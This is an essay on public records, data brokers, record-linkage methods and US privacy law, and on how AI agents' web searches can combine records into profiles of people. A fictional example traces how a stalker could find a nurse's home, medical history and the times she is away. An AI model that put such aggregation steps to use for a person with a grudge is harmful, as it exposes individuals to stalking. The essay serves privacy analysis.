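# From data brokers' dossiers to AI agents' profiles: public records, personal privacy and which protections carry over

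## Public records, data brokers and AI agents

A public record is a document that a government office holds and lets anyone inspect, such as a deed, a court filing or, in some places, a voter registration. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. For decades they have gathered public records and combined them into profiles, or dossiers, each a set of facts about one person from several sources.

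AI agents can now do similar work. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and a page reader. Given a name, it can go through public sources and write a profile without keeping a database of people. Legislators wrote most existing protections with databases in mind, and it is unclear how far those protections bind an agent, its maker or its user.

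### What public records show, and why they are open

In *The Digital Person*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2004) gives four reasons for keeping public records open. Open records let citizens watch what the government does, and let voters look into officials and candidates. They make certain transactions possible, such as selling land or serving someone with a lawsuit. They also help people find out about one another, such as when they trace a lost friend or vet a childminder. Data brokers' business depends mostly on this fourth use.

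Property records are the clearest example of records that must be public to serve their purpose. A deed names the buyer and seller of a piece of land, and the tax assessor's file describes the house on it, including the number of bedrooms, the swimming pool and the value. Recording a deed gives notice to later buyers and creditors, as Marshall County's *Glossary of Terms* explains. A buyer's title search traces past sales back through every earlier owner, and a single gap could hide a rival claim. Fresno County's *The County Recorder* argues for this reason that removing even one document would compromise the entire system. Many offices have put the files online. The Franklin County Recorder's Office, for example, offers a public search at any hour, according to *About the Recorder's Office*.

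Court files are open so that people can see how judges use their power, but they hold far more intimate information than property deeds do. Someone who sues over a car accident must submit medical information, including earlier conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bankruptcy papers list debts, income and employers, and in some states divorce files are public too. Ardia notes in *Privacy and Court Records* that court files have contained Social Security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims. The public can read most federal filings through an online service called PACER, although judges may seal some of them, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website. Federal rules also require the redaction of personal identifiers, under the Judicial Conference's *Privacy Policy for Electronic Case Files* (2008), but redaction leaves in the details of an injury or a marriage, which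 are often what a person would least like a stranger to read.

A voter file typically lists each person's name and address, and often their party affiliation and the elections they voted in. It never shows how anyone voted, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Lists*. Other details vary widely by state. Arizona's list includes phone number, occupation and year of birth but not the day or month, while Arkansas sells anyone a list of names, addresses and precinct numbers, according to the commission's state-by-state table, *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024). Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* gives two main reasons for openness, that outsiders can check that officials are not striking minority voters off the roll and that challengers can reach voters whom the incumbent already knows how to contact. Most states forbid commercial use. The ban is hard to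 enforce because once a state has sold the file, it has little ability to see who copies it or merges it with other data, according to Ballotpedia's *Availability of state voter files*.

States also license nurses, doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and many others, and publish the licences so that patients and clients can check that a practitioner holds one. Hunting and fishing licences are often public too. However, the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act lets state motor vehicle departments release driving records only for limited purposes, such as insurance and law enforcement.

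Many states close birth, marriage and death records for decades, according to *Vital Statistics*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' guide to state law for journalists. Alaska keeps birth records closed for 100 years and marriage and death records for 50. Texas opens birth records after 75 years and death records after 25. In 2021, Washington closed its certificates to the general public, except for a short death certificate that omits the cause of death. Minnesota treats most of this information as public, while West Virginia restricts birth and death certificates but leaves marriage and divorce documents open. When these records are open, they help people prove their identity and find heirs. But a birth record can also give the date and place of birth, the parents' names and the mother's maiden name, which many companies have used as a password.

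Data brokers take statistics about small areas from the Census Bureau, not individual people's answers. A 1978 law bars the US government from releasing a person's census answers to anyone but that person or a legal heir until 72 years after the count, according to the bureau's *The 72-Year Rule*. The most recent individual answers open to the public are from the 1950 census, which the National Archives released in April 2022. *Data Brokers* (2014), a study of nine companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found that the bureau supplies figures on the ethnicity, age, education, income and commuting times of the people on particular city blocks. Brokers can infer one person's income from such data, so the income figure in a profile may be based on what the neighbours earn. The bureau changed its access rules in January 2026, but this did not affect the confidentiality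 of individual answers. It deleted two sections that only restated statutes still in force, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026).

### Kinds of data broker

A people-search site is a data broker that sells profiles of named individuals to the public or shows them for free. A visitor types in a name, phone number or email address and gets a profile that may include past addresses, relatives, neighbours, and property and court records. Three of the nine companies in the Federal Trade Commission's study sold this kind of product, and together they earned over $52 million from it in 2012.

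Marketing brokers sell to businesses that want an audience, and they treat people mainly as members of categories. They mix recorded facts with guesses, such as inferring an "interest in boating" from a boating licence. A category called "Soccer Moms" might include every woman between 21 and 45 who has children and has bought sporting goods in the past two years. The Federal Trade Commission found more sensitive categories, such as "Diabetes Interest" and "Expectant Parent".

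Risk brokers help banks and shops check that customers are who they say they are. Their products might flag a Social Security number that has recently been linked to many addresses. Background-check companies report on people who apply for jobs, homes, loans or insurance, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers these reports. It requires the companies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to let people see and correct their files. Whether the Act applies depends on what a report is for, so the same conviction record can be covered in one report and not in another. People-search sites generally tell users not to screen tenants or employees with the results, but the Federal Trade Commission holds that a disclaimer alone does not exempt a product from the Act.

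A single company may sell several of these products, and brokers buy heavily from each other. Seven of the nine brokers in the study traded data among themselves. Some got their state and local records from other brokers, who had arranged an automatic feed from the records office or hired people to compile the files there. A person who finds a wrong fact in a profile may therefore have to trace it back through several companies to its original record.

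### Obscurity, aggregation and context

Practical obscurity is the protection a legally open record has because finding it takes effort. Before offices computerised their files, anyone curious about the value of a stranger's house had to travel to the county or write to the clerk, and could ask for only one person's record at a time. This stopped idle curiosity and bulk copying, but not a determined searcher. The US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest of this kind in 1989, in a case about FBI criminal-history summaries. In *Access and Aggregation*, Solove (2002) builds a general account of privacy on the same idea, that people expect a limit on how accessible a fact is, which is a weaker demand than secrecy. He found that most courts held to the older view that a fact in an open record is no longer private.

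Aggregation means joining separate facts about a person. Together they can reveal more than each did alone, so a profile can do harm even when every item in it looks dull. One court, deciding whether officials could release a list, reasoned that names and addresses are not ordinarily "personal, intimate, or embarrassing". Solove answers in his book that the harm comes from the combination, since an address in a tax roll means much more to someone who also knows the owner's habits. Joining records also creates errors. The broker has to decide whether two records describe the same person, a task known as record linkage. The commission found that some brokers would assign a golfing interest recorded for Jane Doe to a Jane Dae at the same address.

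Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed it to explain what could be wrong with watching people in public, where they have hidden nothing. Some norms govern what is appropriate to reveal in a setting. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a patient tells a doctor about her body but not her salary. Other norms govern where the information may go next. According to the *Privacy* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object to the doctor selling them to a marketing company. To judge a flow, one therefore asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives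 it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. The theory is less helpful where people disagree about the norms, as they do about what public records are for.

### How an AI agent searches

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and writes a search query. A search tool returns a list of pages, and the model opens some of them, adding their text to the request and any notes it has already made. It uses all of this to work out what is still missing and write the next query, and repeats this until it has enough to write an answer. Designs vary, but browser agents, research agents and general-purpose agents all use what they have retrieved to choose their next step, according to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026).

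*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots search the web in ordinary use. The study draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with logs of the queries and results. When a chatbot searched, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and some prompts led to well over ten. The words in later queries came partly from the user's earlier messages and partly from pages the agent had just found. Taking search terms from those pages is the important step for profiling, because a street or an employer's name on one page can be used to find the next.

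A search engine returns a list of results for each query, but the user has to read them, notice that two concern the same person, and decide what to search for next. This work was part of what kept public records practically obscure, even after they moved to the web.

A language model can also answer without searching, using information stored in its parameters during training. The parameters hold nothing about events after the training data ends and usually very little about people who seldom appear in print. Amani and colleagues found that claims with no support in the search results, which probably came from the model's parameters, were often inaccurate. Users cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will search. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The citations in an answer do not always show its sources either, since some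 claims rested on pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited.

A broker collects data on nearly everybody in advance. One company in the commission's study held 3,000 categories of data for almost every consumer in the United States. An agent can start with just a name and no data already collected. Researchers have begun to test how well agents combine public traces of a person in this way, including in *Profiling for Pennies*.

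### Anna Bell, an invented example

Anna Bell is a fictional nurse who lives in the fictional town of Millbrook. She has left five traces, four in public records and one on a running club's website.

| Trace | What it shows alone |
|---|---|
| Professional licence | Anna M. Bell is a registered nurse in Millbrook, and her licence is in force |
| Court filing, 2021 | A nurse named Anna M. Bell sued a driver after a crash; she hurt her back and had treatment for anxiety |
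| Deed, 2023 | Anna M. Bell, the only buyer, bought 14 Alder Lane |
| Voter entry | Anna Marie Bell, born in 1984, is registered at 14 Alder Lane, with her party and the elections she voted in; no other voter is registered there |
| Club newsletter, 2024 | "Our nurse Anna Bell", running again after her accident, leads the Tuesday group at 6:30 p.m. and held the summer supper at her new house on Alder Lane |

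Each entry is fairly harmless in its original context. The licence reassures patients, the deed protects the house's next buyer, and the club's members need to know when to meet.

Suppose a man with a grudge against the hospital remembers only her name and her job. A search for a nurse called Anna Bell in Millbrook brings up the licence and the newsletter. The newsletter mentions an accident, which leads him to the court filing, and a street, which leads him to the deed. The deed gives the house number, and the voter entry at that address adds her age and her politics. He now knows where she lives, that she probably lives alone, what she was treated for, and that her house is likely to be empty on Tuesday evenings, though that last detail is not in any of the five documents. The newsletter, the only one not produced by a government office, provides most of the links between them. Without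 it, only a fairly common name connects the nurse to the house.

The example also shows how combining records can go wrong. If another Anna M. Bell in Millbrook had gone bankrupt, a careless search would add the other woman's debts to the nurse's profile, and the finished text might show no sign of the mistake. On Nissenbaum's view, even the correct profile is objectionable, because Anna shared each piece of information for a specific purpose. She described her anxiety to a court so that it could assess her damages, and she told her clubmates about the house because they were coming to supper.

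An agent might not find all five traces. The court's website may require an account, and the election office may show its list only at the counter. But a broker may have sent someone to that counter and sold the same facts to a people-search site, which an agent with a page reader may be able to open.

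## 1959–1989: Matching records by computer, and the first limits on dossiers

The man searching for Anna Bell had to judge whether the nurse, the litigant and the home buyer were the same woman. A company with millions of records cannot do this by eye. The standard way to automate it came from Canadian public health research that aimed to count families rather than to profile anyone.

### Linking births to marriages

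In the late 1950s, scientists at Atomic Energy of Canada and the national statistics bureau wanted to know whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than other families. This meant following each family through registers that had never been joined. In 1959 Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* that a computer could link the records. For the 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955, they searched for the parents' marriage among the province's 114,471 marriages of the previous ten years. They also noted that the facts a modern society routinely records about a person would together "form an extensively documented history of his life".

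Because of small errors in the records, the two documents disagreed on a spelling, an initial, a birthplace or some other detail in about 10 percent of the true pairs involving live births. The team therefore converted surnames to Soundex, a code that keeps the first letter and turns the next consonants into digits, so that Bell and Beale both become B400. The computer compared a birth only with marriages in which the codes for both the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name matched those on the birth record. Nearly 80 percent of the coded pairs of surnames occurred only once in the marriage file, so a birth rarely had more than one or two candidate marriages.

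It then scored each candidate. If both records gave the husband's birthplace as Switzerland, that was much stronger evidence of a match than if both gave British Columbia, where so many husbands were born. Suppose a share p of people come from a given place. Two records of the same man will both give that place about p of the time, and two records of different men about p × p of the time, so agreement on it multiplies the odds of a true match by 1/p. Newcombe and his colleagues took logarithms to base 2 so that they could add the scores for separate items. On this scale, 10 points correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

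The procedure found about 98.3 percent of the true links, and 0.7 percent of the links it made were false. Extra facts helped even when they were unreliable. Among births and marriages for which the team had the couple's ages, using the ages cut false links from 1.2 percent to 0.23 percent. But Newcombe and colleagues warned that false links would increase in proportion to the size of the file searched. British Columbia was a small province, and a national file would need more facts about each person to reach the same accuracy.

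### The Fellegi–Sunter rule

Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at the Canadian bureau, supplied the theory. *Theory for Record Linkage* describes each field, such as surname or address, by two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change their names when they marry, and make spelling mistakes. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

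A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's total. A field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. Counting the fields that agree would give a matching birth date no more weight than a matching sex. As the Statistical Society of Canada explains, counting also produces ties when one record matches two others on the same number of fields.

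The computer then compares the total with two thresholds. It declares a link if the total is above the upper threshold and a non-link if it is below the lower one. Anything in between is a "possible link", which a clerk has to examine. The operator sets the thresholds by deciding how often the system may link records of two different people and how often it may fail to link two records of the same person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two such error rates, ranking the record pairs by m/u leaves the clerk as few as possible to examine.

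Clerks are expensive, but under the theory an operator can do without them by accepting more errors and letting the two thresholds meet. Fellegi and Sunter suggested choosing the error rates by weighing the losses that each kind of mistake causes. The operator decides which losses to include. A mailing company that confuses two women wastes a stamp, and it has no particular reason to count the harm to either of them.

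Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other is also impractical. Two files of 100,000 records make 10 billion pairs, more than any computer of 1969 could economically compare. The usual remedy is blocking, which sorts both files into groups, for example by Soundex code, and compares records only within the same group. All other pairs are treated as non-links without being compared. Blocking avoids most of the comparisons and some false links, but it misses every true pair whose records fall into different groups.

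### Finding Anna Bell among 250 million people

Suppose a data broker buys a warranty card on which Anna Bell wrote her surname, date of birth and postcode, and wants to find her in a file of 250 million adults. The figures below are illustrative.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
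| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | −2.3 |

If all three fields agree, the total weight is 37.4. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry in the file is Anna's are 1 to 250 million, or −27.9 on the same scale. Adding the two gives 9.5, which corresponds to odds of about 737 to 1 that both records are hers. Without logarithms, the calculation is 950 × 24,250 × 8,000 ÷ 250,000,000.

Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds do not depend on these starting odds, because their error rates apply separately to true pairs and to false ones. But judging whether a particular link is right requires them. In a file this large, a system that wrongly joined only one in a million pairs of strangers would still attach about 250 strangers to Anna's card.

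Suppose she filled in the card after moving to Alder Lane, and the file has only her old postcode. The postcode's contribution drops from +13.0 to −2.3, and the odds fall to about 1 to 54. A broker that links at 100 to 1 and rejects at 1 to 100 would have to send the pair to a clerk. If the file lists both postcodes, the new one agrees again, but having two on file roughly doubles the chance of a coincidence, so the odds recover to about 369 to 1 instead of 737 to 1. Brokers keep address histories because an old address, though of little use for sending post, connects records from different parts of a person's life.

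The arithmetic assumes that the fields are independent, both among true pairs and among false ones. This assumption can fail within families. A twin sister living in the same house would share Anna's surname, birth date and postcode, and would score the same 737 to 1. It can also fail when a woman marries, since she may change her name and address in the same month. Fellegi and Sunter conceded that the weights lose their meaning as probabilities when fields depend on each other, but believed the linking itself would still work if the files contained enough identifying information. Blocking by surname would cut the 250 million comparisons to about 250,000, but the broker would then miss any record Anna had left under another surname.

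### The National Data Center, 1965–1968

While the Canadians were refining their method, American economists were asking their government to bring its files together. In April 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, chaired by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, proposed a national data center. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history of the proposal by a Census Bureau historian, twenty federal agencies held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, hired the economist Edgar Dunn to review the idea. Dunn backed it, and argued that storing the tapes together would achieve little unless the center could also link the records in one file with those in another. A presidential task force under Carl Kaysen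 endorsed the center in October 1966.

By then Congress was already hostile. Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings in July 1966 at which the center's advocates could not explain how it differed from a system for compiling dossiers. Gallagher accepted that they did not intend to build such a system. He told the House, "Our concern is what an innocent statistical center could turn into" if officials came under pressure to add more and more information. He also listed the risks of data errors, malfunctions, misuse by staff or through remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. Newspapers raised similar concerns under headlines such as "A Giant Peeping Tom". A Senate survey begun the same year found that federal agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals.

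Dunn later called the scant treatment of privacy in his report "a gigantic oversight". His defence was that a statistical system produces totals, whereas an intelligence system produces information about individuals. That difference is real, but it concerns what a system releases. To learn how training affects wages, for example, the center would have had to match each person's training record to their tax record, and so hold both in identifiable form. Economists wanted the center because it could match records in this way, but the same capacity would have made dossiers possible.

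Some researchers thought the alarm was misplaced because the center would not collect anything new. T.J. Vander Noot, of the Economic Council of Canada, wrote in 1968 that it merely concentrated existing confidentiality problems. This is little reassurance to anyone worried about aggregation, since the critics feared concentration itself. Ruggles argued more convincingly that central control could protect files that individual agencies were handling badly.

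The Budget Bureau's director agreed in February 1967 that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples, and in August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing it until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy. By 1970 nobody in the budget office was working on it. The separate files remained, but the Census Bureau had told its advisers in 1967 that most government records were in no condition to be matched and that matching the rest would be very expensive. For the time being, the cost of matching gave people much of the protection that a privacy law would have. *Look* magazine pointed out in 1968 that if agencies could match one another's data, the country would have a data center whether or not anyone founded one.

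Bassney and Clemens (2023) argue in *When the State Chooses Not to See* that the decision not to build a state system left a gap. Private companies faced no comparable prohibition. Credit bureaus already kept files on people's debts and reputations, and Congress chose to regulate those files rather than forbid them.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is Title VI of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-508* (1970). It applies to "consumer reports" from "consumer reporting agencies", which it defines in terms of each other. An agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to furnish consumer reports to third parties, for money or on a cooperative nonprofit basis. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that meets two tests.

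Almost all information passes the subject-matter test, which requires it to bear on how good a credit risk the person is, or on their character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. Anna Bell's Tuesday runs would probably count as part of her way of life. The purpose test requires that someone use, expect to use or have collected the information, at least in part, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, for a job, or for another purpose that the Act authorises.

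Public records are not exempt. If a company sells a summary of Anna's lawsuit to a hospital deciding whether to hire her, the summary is a consumer report, even though anyone could have read the original at the courthouse. If the company sells the summary to an old school friend, it is generally not a consumer report, unless the company collected the information, or expected buyers to use it, for decisions about eligibility. The Federal Trade Commission later used this test against the people-search site Spokeo. A hospital manager who reads the file at the courthouse herself is not a consumer reporting agency, because she is not furnishing reports to anyone.

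The U.S. Code's *Title 15* still contains both definitions almost word for word, and any argument that the Act covers an AI agent has to start from them. Congress has since added a definition of "reseller", an agency that merges information from other agencies' databases without keeping a database of the merged information.

An agency may furnish a report for a listed purpose "and no other". A court may order one, and consumers may ask in writing for reports on themselves to go to someone. Otherwise the agency must have reason to believe that the recipient wants the report for one of these uses:

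- a credit transaction with the consumer, including the review or collection of an account
- employment, which covers promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring
- underwriting the consumer's insurance
- deciding on a licence or government benefit, where the law requires officials to consider the applicant's finances
- another legitimate business need in a transaction that involves the consumer.

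The list of permitted purposes does not include curiosity or a grudge. New customers must identify themselves and certify why they want the information, and the agency must make a reasonable effort to check. Under the 1970 text, anyone who knowingly obtained a report under false pretences faced up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. These rules would have done more than any others of the period to stop the man looking for Anna, but only if he went to a credit bureau.

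The duty of accuracy requires an agency to follow reasonable procedures "to assure maximum possible accuracy". An error does not by itself prove a violation, because the duty applies to the agency's methods. Congress was stricter about public records in reports to employers. If such a record is likely to hurt someone's chances of a job, the agency must either tell the person that it is reporting the record, and to whom, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the record is complete and up to date. An agency that chooses the second option must check whether a court has dismissed the charge before it reports an arrest.

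The Act also barred agencies from reporting most lawsuits, arrests, convictions and other adverse facts after seven years, or bankruptcies after 14, even if they remained in court records. The limits did not apply to reports for large loans, large life insurance policies or jobs paying $20,000 or more, which was a good salary in 1970.

Consumers gained a right to learn the nature and substance of everything in their files except medical information. The agency also had to name most of its sources and everyone who had received a report for employment in the past two years or for any other purpose in the past six months. A lender, insurer or employer who turned someone down on the basis of a report had to say so and name the agency. The agency could charge a reasonable fee for disclosing the file, but not if the person asked within 30 days of being notified.

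If a consumer disputed an item, the agency had to reinvestigate within a reasonable time, unless it had reasonable grounds to think the dispute frivolous. It had to delete anything that proved wrong or that it could no longer verify. If the two sides still disagreed, the consumer could add a short statement, which the agency could limit to 100 words, and later reports had to mention the dispute. At the consumer's request, the agency had to send the correction to recent recipients.

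Consumers could sue for their actual losses and legal fees when an agency was negligent, and for punitive damages as well when it broke the law willfully. In return, they could not sue agencies for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information learned through the disclosures the Act required, unless the information was false and the agency had acted with malice or willful intent to injure. People could read their files but could not refuse to have one, and a bureau could go on selling a file that was accurate and recent.

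### Fair information practices and the Privacy Act

The most influential general statement of what record keepers owe people came from a committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Its report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, appeared in July 1973 and proposed a Code of Fair Information Practices with five principles:

1. No system of personal records may be secret.
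2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose, or passing it on for one, without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
5. An organisation that keeps or shares personal records must make sure that they are reliable for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

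The third principle goes further than the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets a credit bureau collect a court record and sell it to an employer regardless of why the record was created. The HEW committee would have made the original purpose a limit on later uses, much as Nissenbaum later did with the norms of the original setting. The principle is hard to apply to public records, though, because opening a record to everyone means giving up control over why people read it. All five principles also assume that an organisation runs the record system and can tell a citizen what is in it.

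With the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress turned the code into law for one record keeper, the federal government. An agency that asks people for information must tell them its authority for asking, whether they have to answer and how it will use the answer, as Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, explained. People can inspect and copy their records and have errors corrected. The Senate committee behind the bill had the data center in mind. According to Kraus, its report warned against "formal or de facto national data banks" without statutory guarantees. When Congress added rules for computer matching between agencies in 1988, it stated that nothing in them authorised a national data bank.

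The Act has large gaps even within the government. It covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier, so it can miss personal information in files organized another way. It also lets an agency disclose records without the person's consent for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them. Agencies have often interpreted that phrase broadly.

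The Privacy Act's most important limit for public records is whom it binds. Apart from a provision on Social Security numbers, it does not apply to state and local governments, which hold most of the public records that go into a profile. It also does not apply to private companies that copy those records, and it covers none of Anna Bell's five traces.

### The Reporters Committee case

In a case about FBI rap sheets, the Supreme Court came closer than Congress had to treating a compilation as different from its parts. Rap sheets summarize a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The FBI had them on over 24 million people and usually kept each one until its subject reached 80. Police forces around the country supplied the entries voluntarily. Some sheets were incomplete, and some included entries about other people with similar names, which is the error that record linkage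 tries to control.

A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, had asked for the records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI refused, but released the records of three of the men after they died. The requesters sued in 1979 and eventually narrowed the case to matters of public record in the rap sheet of Charles Medico, the only one of the four still alive. The government said it had no record of financial crimes by him, but would not say whether it had records of other crimes.

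They argued that repeating a public fact could hardly invade anyone's privacy, because an arrest or a conviction happens in public and a court or police station has a record of it. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 7(C) protects law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to be an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The appeals court largely agreed with them that releasing public facts was no such invasion.

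In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of them, considered how hard the information was to get in practice. The separate events might be on record in many places, but 47 states substantially restricted summaries of a person's criminal history. Summaries from the other three, Florida, Wisconsin and Oklahoma, left out arrests and convictions in other states. A rap sheet was therefore a compilation of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", a phrase that the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* soon quoted to federal agencies. The person it described had a privacy interest in its "practical obscurity", even though no single entry was secret.

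As for the public interest in disclosure, the Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little or nothing about how the FBI does its job. The requester's identity and motives did not count, so a reporter investigating corruption had no better claim than a curious neighbour. Stevens concluded that privacy would outweigh disclosure whenever someone asked for a private citizen's rap sheet, so courts need not weigh each case.

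Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the rule was too broad. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, Vile (2009) recounts Blackmun's example of a candidate for Congress with a conviction for tax fraud, whose rap sheet voters might have good reason to want. The objection is strong because vetting candidates is one of Solove's four reasons for open records.

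The decision did not restrain private compilers, because it interpreted an exemption in a law about what federal agencies must release. It left the original court records open. A company could still send clerks to courthouses in every county and type the results into a computer, because Exemption 7(C) applied only to records held by federal agencies such as the FBI. The company had to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it sold the results to employers, but neither that Act nor the Privacy Act generally prevented it from selling them to people who were only curious.

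The obscurity the Court protected also depended on the technology of 1989, and the ruling gave people no right to keep it. As counties put their indexes on computers, collecting the records became cheaper, and a private company could sell much the same summary the FBI had to withhold.

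## 1990–2017: Look-up services and people-search sites

By the mid-1990s, private companies known in the trade as individual reference services, or look-up services, were selling such summaries over telephone lines. *Individual Reference Services*, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1997 report to Congress, described how a private investigator could now look for a parent who owed child support by typing a few search terms into a laptop instead of driving between records offices. A search cost from about $1.50 to more than $500. One website offered to run any name through 1,000 databases holding 100 billion records for a flat fee, although FTC staff did not check the claim.

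Most of the older services dealt only with businesses, which had to apply for an account and install special software. The web made it much easier to sell to everyone else. Anyone could buy records from a wholesaler and open a site for as little as $19.95 a month, and people-search sites developed from this trade.

### How a broker builds a profile

For its 2014 study, the Federal Trade Commission required nine data brokers to answer questions about their methods. The products it examined earned the brokers about $426 million in 2012, including $196 million from marketing products and $178 million from risk products. Suppose a broker using their methods wants to add the deed for 14 Alder Lane to its file on Anna Bell, the fictional nurse.

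The broker first has to get the deed. It may receive a bulk file from the county or from another broker, often through a daily feed. If the county has only paper, the broker scans it or pays typists to enter it. Brokers collect web pages with a crawler, a program that visits chosen sites on a schedule and copies what it finds. Many suppliers sell only fixed sets of data, so brokers often receive more than they asked for and look for a use for the rest. The nine brokers generally did not check the accuracy of government records, but some tested commercial files, for example by looking up an employee whose real birth date they knew.

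Next, software puts the record into a standard form. It splits "BELL ANNA M" into separate fields and rewrites the address in the Postal Service's format, so that "North 32nd Street" and "32nd Street North" match. A broker may also fill in a missing middle initial, check whether the person has moved, and delete the records of people on the government's list of deaths. Fraud-detection products keep those records because a thief may try to open an account in a dead person's name.

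The broker must then decide whose deed it is, which is the record linkage problem that Fellegi and Sunter formalised. The nine brokers set their matching rules according to how serious a mistake would be for their clients. A marketing product might need only a name and address to match. An identity-verification product might also require the driver's licence and Social Security numbers to match, so that a shop does not turn away John Doe Senior for something done by John Doe Junior, who lives at the same address. If the deed matches, the broker attaches it to a persistent identifier, a number that stays the same when Anna's name or address changes.

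Three of the nine brokers kept a file on each person. Two others kept a long list of dated events, such as someone opening a bank account from a certain address, and assembled a person's profile from it only when a client ran a query.

The broker adds commercial data to the public records. One supplier to the nine brokers had the purchase histories of 190 million people from more than 2,600 merchants, and another had sorted 240 million people into 1,000 interest categories using surveys, warranty cards and contests. Brokers also make predictions. For example, they might work out what last year's buyers of camping gear have in common and label other people with the same traits as likely buyers. Anna could therefore be in a category because of what strangers bought. The labels can be unflattering, such as "Rural Everlasting" for single people over 66 with little education and low net worth.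 A motorcycle dealer might use the category "Biker Enthusiasts" to send coupons, but an insurer could treat it as a sign of risk, according to the study.

The nine brokers got most of their data from other brokers, so resale spread any errors. Their contracts with those suppliers usually promised only best efforts at accuracy. People-search sites typically left the last step of matching to the customer. Someone searching for Mike Smith might have to choose between "Mike D. Smith" and "Micheal Smith".

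Finally, the broker has to keep the profile up to date. Some sources send changes in real time, others once a year or never. One broker added three billion records a month. A broker may compare each new file with the last one and ask for a replacement if, for example, everyone whose surname begins with A is missing. Updates also restore data that a broker has deleted. The three people-search companies told the agency that deletion would be futile because their crawlers would find the same facts again. Two of them offered suppression instead, keeping a record but not showing it. This could also fail, because a request from Jonathan Doe might not cover records listed under Jon Doe.

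### How few facts identify a person

A broker can sometimes link two records without a name. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million in the 1990 census, were probably the only people with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, full birth date and sex. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61 percent for the 1990 census and 63 percent for the 2000 census.

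Simple arithmetic helps explain why so many people are unique. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations. If all were equally common, the chance that nobody else in a postcode of n people shares Anna's combination would be (1 − 1/58,400)^(n−1). This is about 92 percent in a postcode of 5,000 people, 71 percent in one of 20,000 and 42 percent in one of 50,000. The national figure therefore depends heavily on how many people live in large postcodes and on how their ages cluster, as they do around a university.

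To identify someone whose combination of birth date, sex and postcode is unique, a searcher needs a second file that lists those facts with a name. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and used it to pick out Governor William Weld's record from hospital data on public employees, which a state agency had released without names. Six people on the voter list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. Daniel Barth-Jones objected in 2012 that many adults in Cambridge were not on the list, and one of them could also have matched. News reports of Weld's collapse at a public event had also made his identity unusually easy to confirm. The objection weakens the claim that a voter list alone can prove a match, but it applies less to brokers, who buy many lists and can fill the gaps in one from another.

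### Rebecca Schaeffer and the driver-records law

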